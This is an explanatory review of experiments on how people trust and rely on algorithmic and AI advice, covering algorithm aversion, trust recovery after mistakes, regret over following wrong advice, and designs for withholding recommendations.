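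Sometimes withholding advice improved people's decisions in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), but apparently for a different reason. In the experiment, 1,096 people predicted how likely defendants were to break their release terms. One group made a prediction and then saw the algorithm's estimate only if a second program, trained on earlier participants' mistakes, predicted that it would help, which happened in 37% of cases. This group's average accuracy score was 0.781, compared with 0.770 for people who always saw the estimate after making their own prediction and 0.719 for people who never saw it.

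People who always saw the estimate accepted it only 31% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw it selectively and 68% for those who saw it at random moments. Scarcity therefore seems to have made people take the advice more seriously, even when it appeared at random. The timing mattered as well, since the random group scored only 0.755. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that withholding advice helps people who follow it too much, but here it helped people who had been following it too little.

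*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested several recommendation designs in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants and could earn a $2 bonus for a correct decision. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but only 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good.

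| Recommendations that participants received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| The best guess, withheld where participants would probably do better alone | 78.8% |
| A recommendation for every applicant, based only on sales and communications | 81.6% |
| The same, withheld for some applicants | 80.1% |

Withholding some recommendations scored higher than the ordinary best guess. The highest score came from a design that withheld none, ignored the engineers and concentrated on the cases that participants found hard, but its lead over the version that withheld some was too small to be statistically reliable.

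Participants never learned whether their decisions were correct, and they faced no extra penalty for mistakes they made by going against the algorithm's advice. The game therefore shows that withholding advice can help, but not that it helps by reducing the fear of overruling an algorithm. Testing that explanation directly would require varying the penalty.

Of the 961 people who received recommendations, 376 gave at least one wrong answer to questions about how their algorithm worked. The differences between designs were clearer among those who answered every question correctly and largely disappeared among the rest. A designer who withholds advice therefore has to make sure users understand why it is missing.

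## How far does trust fall after an AI is seen to make a mistake?

A user who knows that an AI has a long record of good advice should trust it only slightly less after one mistake. In experiments, people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often bet on a less accurate human, usually themselves, while people who have seen no mistakes tend to prefer the algorithm. But in a ten-round experiment, one bad forecast put users off an algorithm no more than it put them off a human expert.

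### How far trust should fall

Suppose the traveller has checked 20 of the chatbot's fare predictions and found 16 of them right, so she estimates its accuracy at 0.80. If the next prediction is wrong, the record becomes 16 out of 21, and her estimate should drop to about 0.76.

A mistake should reduce a user's trust more when the AI has a short record. If the AI has been right in 4 of 5 predictions, an error should lower the user's estimate of its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.67. If it has been right in 160 of 200, an error should hardly change the estimate.

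A correct prediction also changes her estimate less than a wrong one, because she already expects the chatbot to be right. A 17th success would raise her estimate only to 0.81, a quarter as far as the error lowers it. After an error, she needs four correct predictions in a row to return to 0.80. So trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly isn't necessarily biased, since anyone who gives each prediction equal weight will respond to a mostly accurate advisor this way.

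One error should rarely change what she does. If she follows the chatbot whenever she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be right, it would take seven errors in a row to stop her, assuming its record also holds when they disagree.

Counting works less well when some predictions are more informative than others. If the company has just replaced the model behind the chatbot, the old model's successes are weaker evidence about the new one, so a bigger fall in trust is reasonable. A bigger fall is also reasonable when a mistake reveals a deeper problem, such as advice to wait for a sale by an airline that doesn't exist.

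### Watching a model make mistakes

The best-known evidence that people judge algorithms harshly comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people. The algorithms were simple statistical models. In three studies, participants played a business school admissions officer and predicted the class percentile that real students had achieved. In the other two, they predicted a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers.

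The first study split 361 participants into four groups. One group forecast the results of 15 students and learned the true result after each. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the true results. A third group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the last group skipped this stage.

All participants then chose whether their pay for ten new students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The choice applied to all ten students, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the study's results from the original data, gives the number in each group who bet on the model. The table also shows how often participants expected each set of forecasts to come within 5 percentiles.

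| What participants saw first | Bet on the model | Expected success rate of the model | Expected success rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual success rate* | | *18%* | *14%* |

The model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of $10, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own forecasts. The model's average error was 22.1 percentiles, and the participants' was 26.6. People who bet on themselves after watching the model therefore earned less, on average, than they would have by betting on the model.

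Their lower opinion of the model was reasonable, though, because they had expected it to succeed 47% of the time and it succeeded less than a fifth of the time. If that expectation had counted as much as 20 past forecasts, watching 15 more at the actual rate should have lowered it to about 34%. The estimates of those who watched the model fell to 28% or 37%, depending on whether they had also made forecasts themselves.

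The bets are harder to defend, because people who had seen both sets of forecasts still thought, on average, that the model would succeed more often than they would, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. The mistakes therefore seem to have changed people's preferences as well as their beliefs, although participants reported their beliefs after they had chosen.

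People were more forgiving of human mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, those who had seen only their own errors bet on the model about as often as those who had seen nothing. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human's forecasts lowered confidence in the human in only one.

The model had a much bigger advantage over participants in the airline studies. In the larger of the two, with 1,036 participants, its forecasts were off by an average of 4.3 ranks and the participants' by 8.3. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to bet on it, although the effect was weaker than in the first study. Here, those who had seen both sets of forecasts also became too pessimistic about the model. They thought it was typically off by 6.5 ranks, but they judged their own typical error almost exactly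 right.

Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

In the first stage, these people only watched the model's forecasts, with no money at stake. They had not followed the forecasts that failed, so regret over following bad advice cannot explain why they abandoned the model. To find out what regret adds, researchers need to study people who act on an AI's advice and lose as a result.

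Anticipated regret may still have played a part. Participants choosing whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own may have expected a loss to feel worse if it came from the model's. Similarly, Tzini and Jain's participants expected to regret following bad human advice more than ignoring good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues did not ask about regret, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

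### What happens over repeated rounds

Choosing a forecaster once for ten rounds differs from using a chatbot, whose advice a user can follow one day and ignore the next. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) reports a judge-advisor experiment on how reliance changes over time. Participants managed flood protection along a river and predicted the water level in each of ten rounds. They learned the true level after each final forecast and lost money for every centimetre they were wrong.

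The researchers called the advisor "an algorithm" for 42 participants and "an expert" for 45, but showed both groups the same numbers. They made the first forecast badly wrong, so that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, and gave good advice in the other nine rounds.

Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the error did not reduce trust in the algorithm more than trust in the expert. Between rounds 1 and 2, the weight participants gave to the advice changed by almost the same amount in both groups (a difference of 0.007). By round 10, the weight on the algorithm had risen by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert, or by 0.32 more after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. Over the whole experiment, the average weight was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

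The experiment had 87 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 in either direction right after the error, and the 0.28 is only borderline significant. The error also came in the first round, before participants had built up any trust through experience. But they could see the advisor's average error over the last 34 periods, and a user who gave that record full weight would not have changed their mind much after one bad forecast.

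Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, gave people some experience with an AI before it made its mistakes. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

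The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. In the main test, it answered ten questions normally, gave five wrong answers in a row with confidence of 70% or more, and went back to normal for 45 more questions. People who saw those five errors then bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for people who didn't.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

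| Confident errors | Change in average bet | Average earnings per question afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (could be chance) | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 2.9 cents |

One confident error had little effect on trust, which was roughly appropriate given the AI's record. Five errors had a lasting effect. People who had seen them bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents on the last 20 questions, while people who had seen none bet 6.6 and 6.8 cents. A user who judged the AI only by counting its right and wrong answers would have put its accuracy at about 70% before the errors, 47% just after them and 64% by the end. Such a user's trust would have mostly recovered, but the participants' bets did not.

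Bets in this game don't measure only trust in the AI, since someone sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. Lower bets mean people had become less sure when to believe the AI. That is a sensible reaction to an AI that has been confident and wrong five times in a row, but less sensible after 45 questions on which its confidence figures were reliable again.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. The larger fall on the subject with the errors makes sense, because mistakes in mathematics are a better reason to doubt an AI's mathematics than its trivia. Whether the fall on the other subject was too large depends on how strongly an AI's ability in one subject predicts its ability in the other.

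This experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily. The same limit applies to a newer paper, *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025). In its first experiment, 189 people preferred an algorithmic financial adviser to a human one. In the second, which followed 294 people over three rounds, Han and Ko varied the accuracy of the advice and whether an explanation followed an error. A single error accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's trust (η² = 0.141), a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

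A large fall in trust may be justified in an experiment this short, because someone who knows only that an adviser has been right once and wrong once has little reason to put its accuracy above 50%. Participants who knew more about finance lost more trust after an error and regained more after an explanation.

### When people prefer the algorithm

In the control group of the first admissions study, 65% of people bet on the model. This fits *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The weight of advice was 0.45 for those who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because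 the advice was the average of 415 people's guesses.

Logg and colleagues found the same pattern when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). They also asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give 0.14 less weight to the algorithm than to other people.

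Logg and colleagues say their results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues because nobody in their own experiments had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg's participants still relied on algorithms too little. In a further test, they were told that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice from the estimates of 314 people. They should have given the algorithm's advice almost full weight, but they gave it a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's advice.

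Logg and colleagues asked 301 ordinary participants and 70 US national security professionals to predict world events such as Britain's departure from the European Union. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and less than the ordinary participants did. Their predictions were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received advice from an algorithm.

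### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is over how to define algorithm aversion. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) collected more than twenty definitions in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. Some require a person to reject an algorithm that they know to be better, while others include any dislike of algorithms. Filiz and colleagues use the stricter kind, under which someone who gives a computer's advice less weight than a person's is averse to algorithms only if they know the computer is more accurate.

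The definition of aversion affects how to read evidence from outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer errors. This counts as aversion under a broad definition but may not under the strict one, because the managers may never have compared the two methods or seen an algorithm fail.

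Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, tested the broad version of algorithmic aversion with current technology. Participants learned whether five answers to economic questions came from human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not favour the human answers. Antoniou suggests that they may have thought economists and chatbots equally capable and had no wish to side with either. Participants saw no record of the chatbots' past errors, so the result is little evidence of how trust changes after a mistake.

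Other recent experiments that Antoniou describes also had mixed results. Germann and Merkle found in 2023 that investors cared about returns and hardly at all about whether a person or an algorithm managed their money. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found in 2024 that people relied on algorithms more after learning how well they performed, but still relied on them too little.

Seeing errors greatly reduced reliance in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, but it doesn't always have that effect. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer's legal advice after seeing it make mistakes. According to Leffrang and colleagues, nearly 80% of the participants agreed with the flawed system. Dijkstra's participants may not have recognised the mistakes as clearly as people in the Dietvorst studies who saw the true percentile beside every forecast.

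People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no errors. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. People's confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both cases, but they were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves, although seeing the model's errors made people less willing to bet on it in both cases.

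Chatbot users usually choose between the chatbot's advice and their own judgement, so some apparent distrust of AI may be overconfidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found a sign of this when they made the admissions forecasts easier by paying for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. People became more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to bet on the model, but their confidence in the model did not change.

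People seem more averse to algorithms when the stakes are higher, even though choosing the better forecaster then matters more. Filiz and colleagues told participants that an algorithm would carry out a service successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time. Some participants were given a serious service, such as driving passengers, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, and others a trivial one, such as choosing recipes. Participants earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the human cost them an average of 40 cents in every case. They chose the human more often when the consequences were more serious.

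Expected regret or blame could produce this result. The algorithm fails three times in ten and the human four times in ten, so choosing the human would be less painful on average if people felt more than a third worse about a failure by the algorithm because they expected it to be harder to justify. People might well feel this about a misread scan but not about a bland dinner. Participants saw only success rates, not errors, and nobody's scan was at stake, so the result may reflect what people think is proper more than what they would do.

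### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

The evidence indicates that people expect more from machines than from other people, and too much from both. A common explanation for harsh reactions to AI mistakes makes a stronger claim, that people expect machines to be perfect, so a single error destroys their confidence. Leffrang and colleagues and Han and Ko both based predictions on this stronger claim.

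In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would themselves. Participants were far too optimistic, but they did not expect the model to be perfect. Those who had seen no forecasts expected 30 from the model and 17 from themselves, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had watched the model make forecasts still expected it to get about 15 exactly right.

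Disappointment doesn't explain the results well either. In the smaller airline study, participants rated the model's performance against their expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The average rating was 2.99 among those who had watched it and 3.11 among those who had also made their own forecasts, so the model had done about as well as they expected. Leffrang and colleagues measured people's attitudes before the flood task and found no sign that they expected more of the algorithm than of the expert.

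People seem to value perfect answers more than their accuracy warrants. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti in which the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 felt larger to participants than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12. Participants would pay extra for a model with a better chance of being perfect, even when its average performance was no better. Someone with these tastes may prefer a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right and sometimes badly wrong to one who is always slightly wrong.

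This can't be the whole reason people abandoned the model in the airline study, because they thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among those who thought so, 55% of the people who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Beliefs about learning may matter more. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rated a human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If people think that a person will correct an error and a machine will repeat it, a mistake by the machine gives them more reason to expect future mistakes. That belief was reasonable for a fixed statistical model, which would give the same wrong forecast every time it saw the same data. It also means that a mistake should mostly lower people's trust on similar questions. If the traveller's chatbot misjudges fares over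 a public holiday, she has good reason to ignore its advice about the next holiday, but little reason to doubt it about an ordinary week in March.

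## Does following an AI's bad advice make people less willing to use it again?

People who follow an AI's bad advice seem less willing to use it again, but most of the change probably comes from learning that the AI was wrong. In an experiment that recorded trust after every decision, trust fell slightly further when people had followed wrong advice than when they had ignored it. It is unclear whether regret caused the extra fall, because none of the studies both asked about regret and tracked trust over time.

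### Three stories with bad endings

The closest test of this question comes from Stachowicz and Idzikowska, who in 2026 had 212 people imagine buying plane tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive advice from either an AI algorithm or a human expert, and to read that they had either followed or rejected it. All the stories ended badly.

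In the ticket story, which closely resembles the traveller's, the adviser suggests waiting to buy. Participants who followed the advice read that the fare then rose from 542 to 778 złoty. Those who rejected it read that they had bought at 778 złoty and that the fare then fell to 542. In both versions, they overpaid by 236 złoty.

After each story, participants rated their regret, their disappointment and their willingness to take the same adviser's advice next time. The table shows the averages on scales from 1 to 5.

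| | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, AI | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Regret, human expert | 3.96 | 4.07 |
| Disappointment, AI | 3.47 | 3.54 |
| Disappointment, human expert | 3.71 | 3.28 |
| Willingness to take the advice again, AI | 1.86 | 3.56 |
| Willingness to take the advice again, human expert | 2.04 | 3.95 |

Participants who had followed wrong advice were much less willing to take the advice again than those who had rejected right advice, averaging 1.95 versus 3.75. Regret averaged about 4.0 in both groups and did not differ overall between the AI and the expert.

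The same mistake did not clearly reduce participants' willingness to return to the AI more than to the expert, since the difference between 1.86 and 2.04 could be due to chance. Overall, participants were more willing to return to the expert than to the AI (3.00 against 2.71). They also preferred the expert when the advice had been right, so this looks like a general preference for human advice rather than a harsher reaction to an AI's error.

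Regret also varied with the story. In the ticket and jacket stories, participants regretted following the advice slightly more than rejecting it (4.13 against 3.98 for the tickets, 3.94 against 3.69 for the jacket). In the share story, they regretted rejecting it more (4.33 against 4.02). Stachowicz and Idzikowska suggest that the missed profit made rejecting the share advice especially painful. But participants who followed that advice read about the same 35% loss and missed 25% gain.

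The ticket and jacket figures also don't fit the idea that people simply regret actions more than inaction. In those stories, following the advice meant waiting and rejecting it meant buying, so if that idea explained the results, the people who rejected the advice would have felt more regret.

### Wrong advice or regret?

The advice was wrong whenever participants followed it and right whenever they rejected it, so the study can't show whether following the advice or the advice's accuracy caused the gap in willingness. Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge this confound.

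Someone who felt no regret could easily have given the same answers. Suppose the traveller knows nothing about a new chatbot, so she starts by treating it as if it had been right once and wrong once. If its first prediction is wrong, her estimate of its accuracy drops from one in two to one in three. If the prediction is right, her estimate rises to two in three, even if she ignored it. She would be more willing to use the chatbot that was right simply because it has the better record.

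Regret could still explain the gap between the two groups, even though both felt it equally. Regret can turn people against whatever they chose, so a person who regrets following an adviser has a reason to avoid it next time, while a person who regrets ignoring one has a reason to listen.

The study also did not measure how willing participants were to take the advice before the story ended, so a score of 1.95 might be a large fall or a small one. Some researchers compare separate groups instead. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), for example, measures a change in trust by comparing people whose single interaction contained an error with people whose interaction contained none. Stachowicz and Idzikowska had no group in which following the advice turned out well.

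Their measure of regret was weak too. It averaged two statements, "I would wish that my choice had been different" and "I feel responsible for what happened to me". Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a scale's items, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 for the regret and disappointment scales, depending on the story. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. For a two-statement scale, those values mean that the two answers had a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.34.

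Part of the problem may be that the statements measure different things. Someone who followed an expert's bad tip might strongly wish they had chosen otherwise and still feel that the expert was responsible, and averaging the two answers would hide both feelings. This noise makes real differences harder to detect, so the similar regret scores are poor evidence that the two mistakes hurt equally. Participants also imagined the losses, and the football bettors who imagined losing misjudged which loss would feel worse.

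### Does the same advice cause more regret when it comes from an AI?

The label on the advice made little difference to regret in these stories, but a large one when people did real work. Narechania, Endert and Sinha (2025), in *Guidance Source Matters*, asked 87 people to prepare a report on what drives a company's online sales. Participants had to choose 5 to 15 useful columns from a data set of 33. Four of the five groups could ask for up to ten suggestions, and the researchers named a different source to each of these groups. The quality of the suggestions was the same for all four, with seven relevant columns and three irrelevant ones.

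After the task, participants rated how much they had relied on the suggestions and how much they regretted relying on them, from 1 (none at all) to 7 (a lot). The table gives each group's median (middle) rating.

| Stated source | Suggestions requested | Reliance | Regret over relying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Human expert | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Group of human analysts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
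| No source given | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

People who thought the suggestions came from an AI used them at least as much as any other group and regretted it most. Greater reliance can't fully explain their regret, because people who saw no source relied on the suggestions just as much and regretted it less. The AI group also checked the suggested columns more thoroughly than the other two groups with a named source, so they may have been better at spotting irrelevant columns.

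Each group had only 17 or 18 people, and four in each never asked for a suggestion, so they had none to regret. In a regression that controlled for participants' opinions of the suggestions, the AI label added 1.46 points of regret compared with the "group of analysts" label (p = 0.02). When Narechania and colleagues controlled for changes in opinion instead, the effect fell to 1.06 points and could have been chance (p = 0.08).

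Participants also never learned how good their choices were, so they could not have felt regret in the strict sense. They may have been reporting unease about depending on a machine, or doubts about whether their work was their own. They were asked directly about relying on the guidance, whereas the Polish participants rated their choice and their responsibility for it. An AI label might make people regret relying on a machine more without making them regret their choice more.

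Blame may work differently from regret. Beretta and colleagues asked people to imagine going to a shop for one phone, buying another on the advice of a clerk or a website's algorithm, and finding that the first would have suited them better. Participants rated their responsibility for the choice at 8.4 out of 10 after the clerk's advice and 6.6 after the algorithm's. When they considered the same purchase a year later, the ratings were 8.1 and 6.4. Only the second difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043, against 0.091 for the first).

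Feeling less responsible did not make participants feel less regret, although theories that link regret to self-blame predict that it should. The researchers may have missed even a fairly large difference in regret because they kept only 38 of the 85 people they recruited. They excluded most of the others for giving contradictory answers or taking too long. Answers about responsibility also varied much more after the algorithm's suggestion, so some people apparently blamed themselves almost fully and others hardly at all.

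Everybody in the phone story followed the bad suggestion, and the questionnaire measured emotions, not future use. Feeling less responsible could affect future use in either direction. A user who blames the algorithm may stop using it, while a user who feels that a computer's mistake isn't really their fault may keep following its advice and, as Beretta and colleagues warn, take bigger risks.

### Trust after every decision

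*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports an experiment that separates wrong advice people followed from wrong advice they ignored. Seventy-five people looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then completed 40 trials in which they had to pick out the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw what an image-recognition aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

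The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. The table shows the average change in trust from one rating to the next.

| What the participant did | Aid was wrong | Aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the aid's answer | −5.0 | +1.9 |
| Kept a different answer | −3.7 | +1.6 |
| Agreed with the aid from the start | −4.2 | +1.2 |

Trust fell after every kind of error and rose after every kind of success, but an error lowered it about three times as much as a success raised it. This difference is reasonable when the adviser is mostly right, as with the traveller's estimates of her chatbot.

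In the Polish study, trust fell by 5.0 points when participants followed wrong advice and rose by 1.6 points when they ignored right advice, a gap of 6.6 points. Most of the gap comes from the aid's accuracy. When participants ignored the aid, trust changed by 5.3 points less favourably if the aid was wrong than if it was right. Trust fell a further 1.3 points when participants followed the wrong advice instead of ignoring it, which is about a fifth of the gap and statistically reliable (p = 0.01).

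Regret could explain the extra fall, but so could losing the trial. Participants chose between only two pictures, so those who switched to wrong advice always lost the trial and those who resisted it always won. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. On this view, people forgive an aid's mistake more easily when it did no harm.

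In some trials, participants agreed with the aid from the start, so when it was wrong, they lost without having given up a right answer. Their trust fell by 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 among participants who abandoned a right answer. This small difference could reflect regret at having switched, but it could also be chance (p = 0.07).

Starting trust may matter too. People are probably more inclined to follow the aid when they trust it more, and high trust can drop by more points. A drop from 85 to 79 may reflect no stronger a reaction than a drop from 50 to 46. The experiment can't rule this out because participants decided for themselves when to switch.

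Trust in the aid rose slightly less after people ignored correct advice than after they followed it (1.6 against 1.9), and the difference could be chance. If regret also pushed people towards an aid they had wrongly ignored, trust should have risen most after they ignored correct advice. Regret over following wrong advice may therefore have lowered trust in the aid, but there is no sign that regret over ignoring correct advice raised it.

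*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) found the same lopsided pattern in a longer game. People played rock–paper–scissors in sets of 50 rounds with an algorithm's help. They made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their choice or switched. After each round they could see their result and the result they would have had if they had responded to the advice the other way, which gave them the information they needed to feel regret.

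Players who rejected advice in one round tended to reject it in the next. After accepting advice, players' next choice depended more on how the round had turned out. The repeated rejection conflicts with the answers of the Polish participants, who said they would be fairly willing to take the advice next time after wrongly rejecting it. People who imagine missing out on good advice may expect to learn more from the experience than they actually do.

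The players' stubbornness has other possible explanations. Some people may dislike algorithms and reject their advice in most rounds, whatever happened in the previous one. In rock–paper–scissors, good advice also often loses and poor advice often wins, so one result should barely change a player's mind. Gill and colleagues recorded choices but not feelings, so it isn't clear how many players felt regret.

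In the newest study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant before answering again. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they accepted advice from a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and from a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who received no feedback accepted the right assistant's advice 38% of the time and the wrong assistant's 48% of the time. People relied heavily on the assistant at first and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

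So people do stop using a chatbot that is repeatedly and visibly wrong. But feedback could have this effect either by teaching them that the chatbot is unreliable or by making them regret having listened to it, since both require seeing the outcome. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant's accuracy but not whether people followed its advice, and even a participant who had rejected all its wrong answers would have had good reason to stop listening.

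### Regret and disappointment in trust games

Experiments between people suggest that regret could damage trust more than the facts justify. Martinez and Zeelenberg (2015), in *Trust me (or not)*, used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who can send some back. The amount sent is usually increased before the second player receives it, so both can gain if the first trusts the second. In three experiments, regret made players send and return less money, while disappointment made them send and return more.

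If advice worked the same way, the traveller's trust would depend on how she understood her loss. She might use the chatbot less if she thought she should have bought the ticket, but not if she thought the airline was unlucky for everyone. A designer could then influence her trust by drawing attention to either thought, without changing the chatbot's accuracy.

Playing a trust game differs from using a chatbot, however. Sending money to someone can be an act of generosity or an attempt to build a relationship, and a player in a bad mood may want less of both. Following a fare prediction is mainly a bet that it is right. The findings on people are also mixed. Beretta and colleagues mention studies in which regret made people behave more generously and disappointment made them behave less generously.

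The Polish study provides no evidence that disappointment makes people more willing to listen to an adviser again. Participants were more disappointed after following the expert's wrong advice than after rejecting the expert's right advice (3.71 against 3.28), yet they were far less willing to listen to the expert again. Any benefit from disappointment must have been small compared with the damage from being wrong.

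### An experiment that would separate regret from accuracy

Stachowicz and Idzikowska call for a study in which both followed and rejected advice can turn out right or wrong. Researchers would need to randomise whether the advice is right and whether participants follow it. They can easily do the first by deciding in advance which recommendations are wrong, but the second is harder because participants who have to follow the advice haven't made a choice and have little to regret.

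One solution is to leave the choice with participants but give a random half a small push towards the AI's answer, for example by preselecting it on the screen. The researchers would then compare everyone who received the push with everyone who didn't, whether or not they followed the advice. A cash bonus for following the advice would be a stronger push, but it would also give people an excuse for a bad decision and might reduce the regret the experiment is meant to produce.

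The task should have at least three possible answers, so that someone who ignores wrong advice can also lose. This would separate the effect of following the advice from the effect of losing. Participants should rate their trust before they see the advice and again after they learn the result. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a workable routine in which users report their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem, once they know whether they and the AI were right. Another round of advice would show whether participants' behaviour changed as well as their ratings.

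Researchers could also vary regret directly, as Marcatto and colleagues did when they showed blackjack players the card they would have drawn. Everyone in this part of the experiment would follow the same wrong recommendation and lose. Half would then learn that their own first answer had been right, and the other half that it had been wrong too. Both groups would see the same AI mistake, so a larger fall in trust among people who gave up a right answer would be evidence that regret contributed. These people would also have reason to feel more confident in their own ability, so the researchers would need to measure self-confidence separately.

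If trust depends only on the AI's accuracy, wrong advice should lower it equally whether or not people followed the advice. If regret also matters, trust should fall further among those who followed it, and most of the extra fall should disappear when their own answer would also have been wrong.

Such an experiment would need many more people than the roughly 50 per group in Stachowicz and Idzikowska's study. If the extra fall is 1.3 points and people differ about as much as they did in the picture task, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 190 people per group. If the push changed the behaviour of only four people in ten, the average effect would shrink to about 0.5 points, and the experiment would need nearly 1,200 people per group.

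## When does a bad outcome lead people to rely on AI more?

A bad outcome can make people rely on an AI more if they blame themselves for the AI's mistake, or if they expect others to blame them for overruling it. The evidence for self-blame comes mainly from one chess experiment. There is more evidence that other people punish those who overrule an AI, but most of it comes from members of the public judging imaginary court cases.

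Someone who loses out by ignoring an AI's good advice has a sensible reason to rely on the AI more next time. It is harder to explain why someone would rely more on an AI that keeps getting things wrong.

### Blaming oneself for the AI's mistake

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), 100 people solved chess puzzles with an AI's help. On each of 30 puzzles, players chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned how good the final move was and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For one group, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time at first and 20% later. For the other group, the order was reversed.

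The researchers modelled how good and bad experiences changed players' confidence in themselves and in the AI, and how each kind of confidence affected whether they accepted a suggestion. Only self-confidence drove that decision. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that self-confidence was the main influence in every group. Low self-confidence could make players more willing to rely on the AI, and high self-confidence could make them reject it unfairly.

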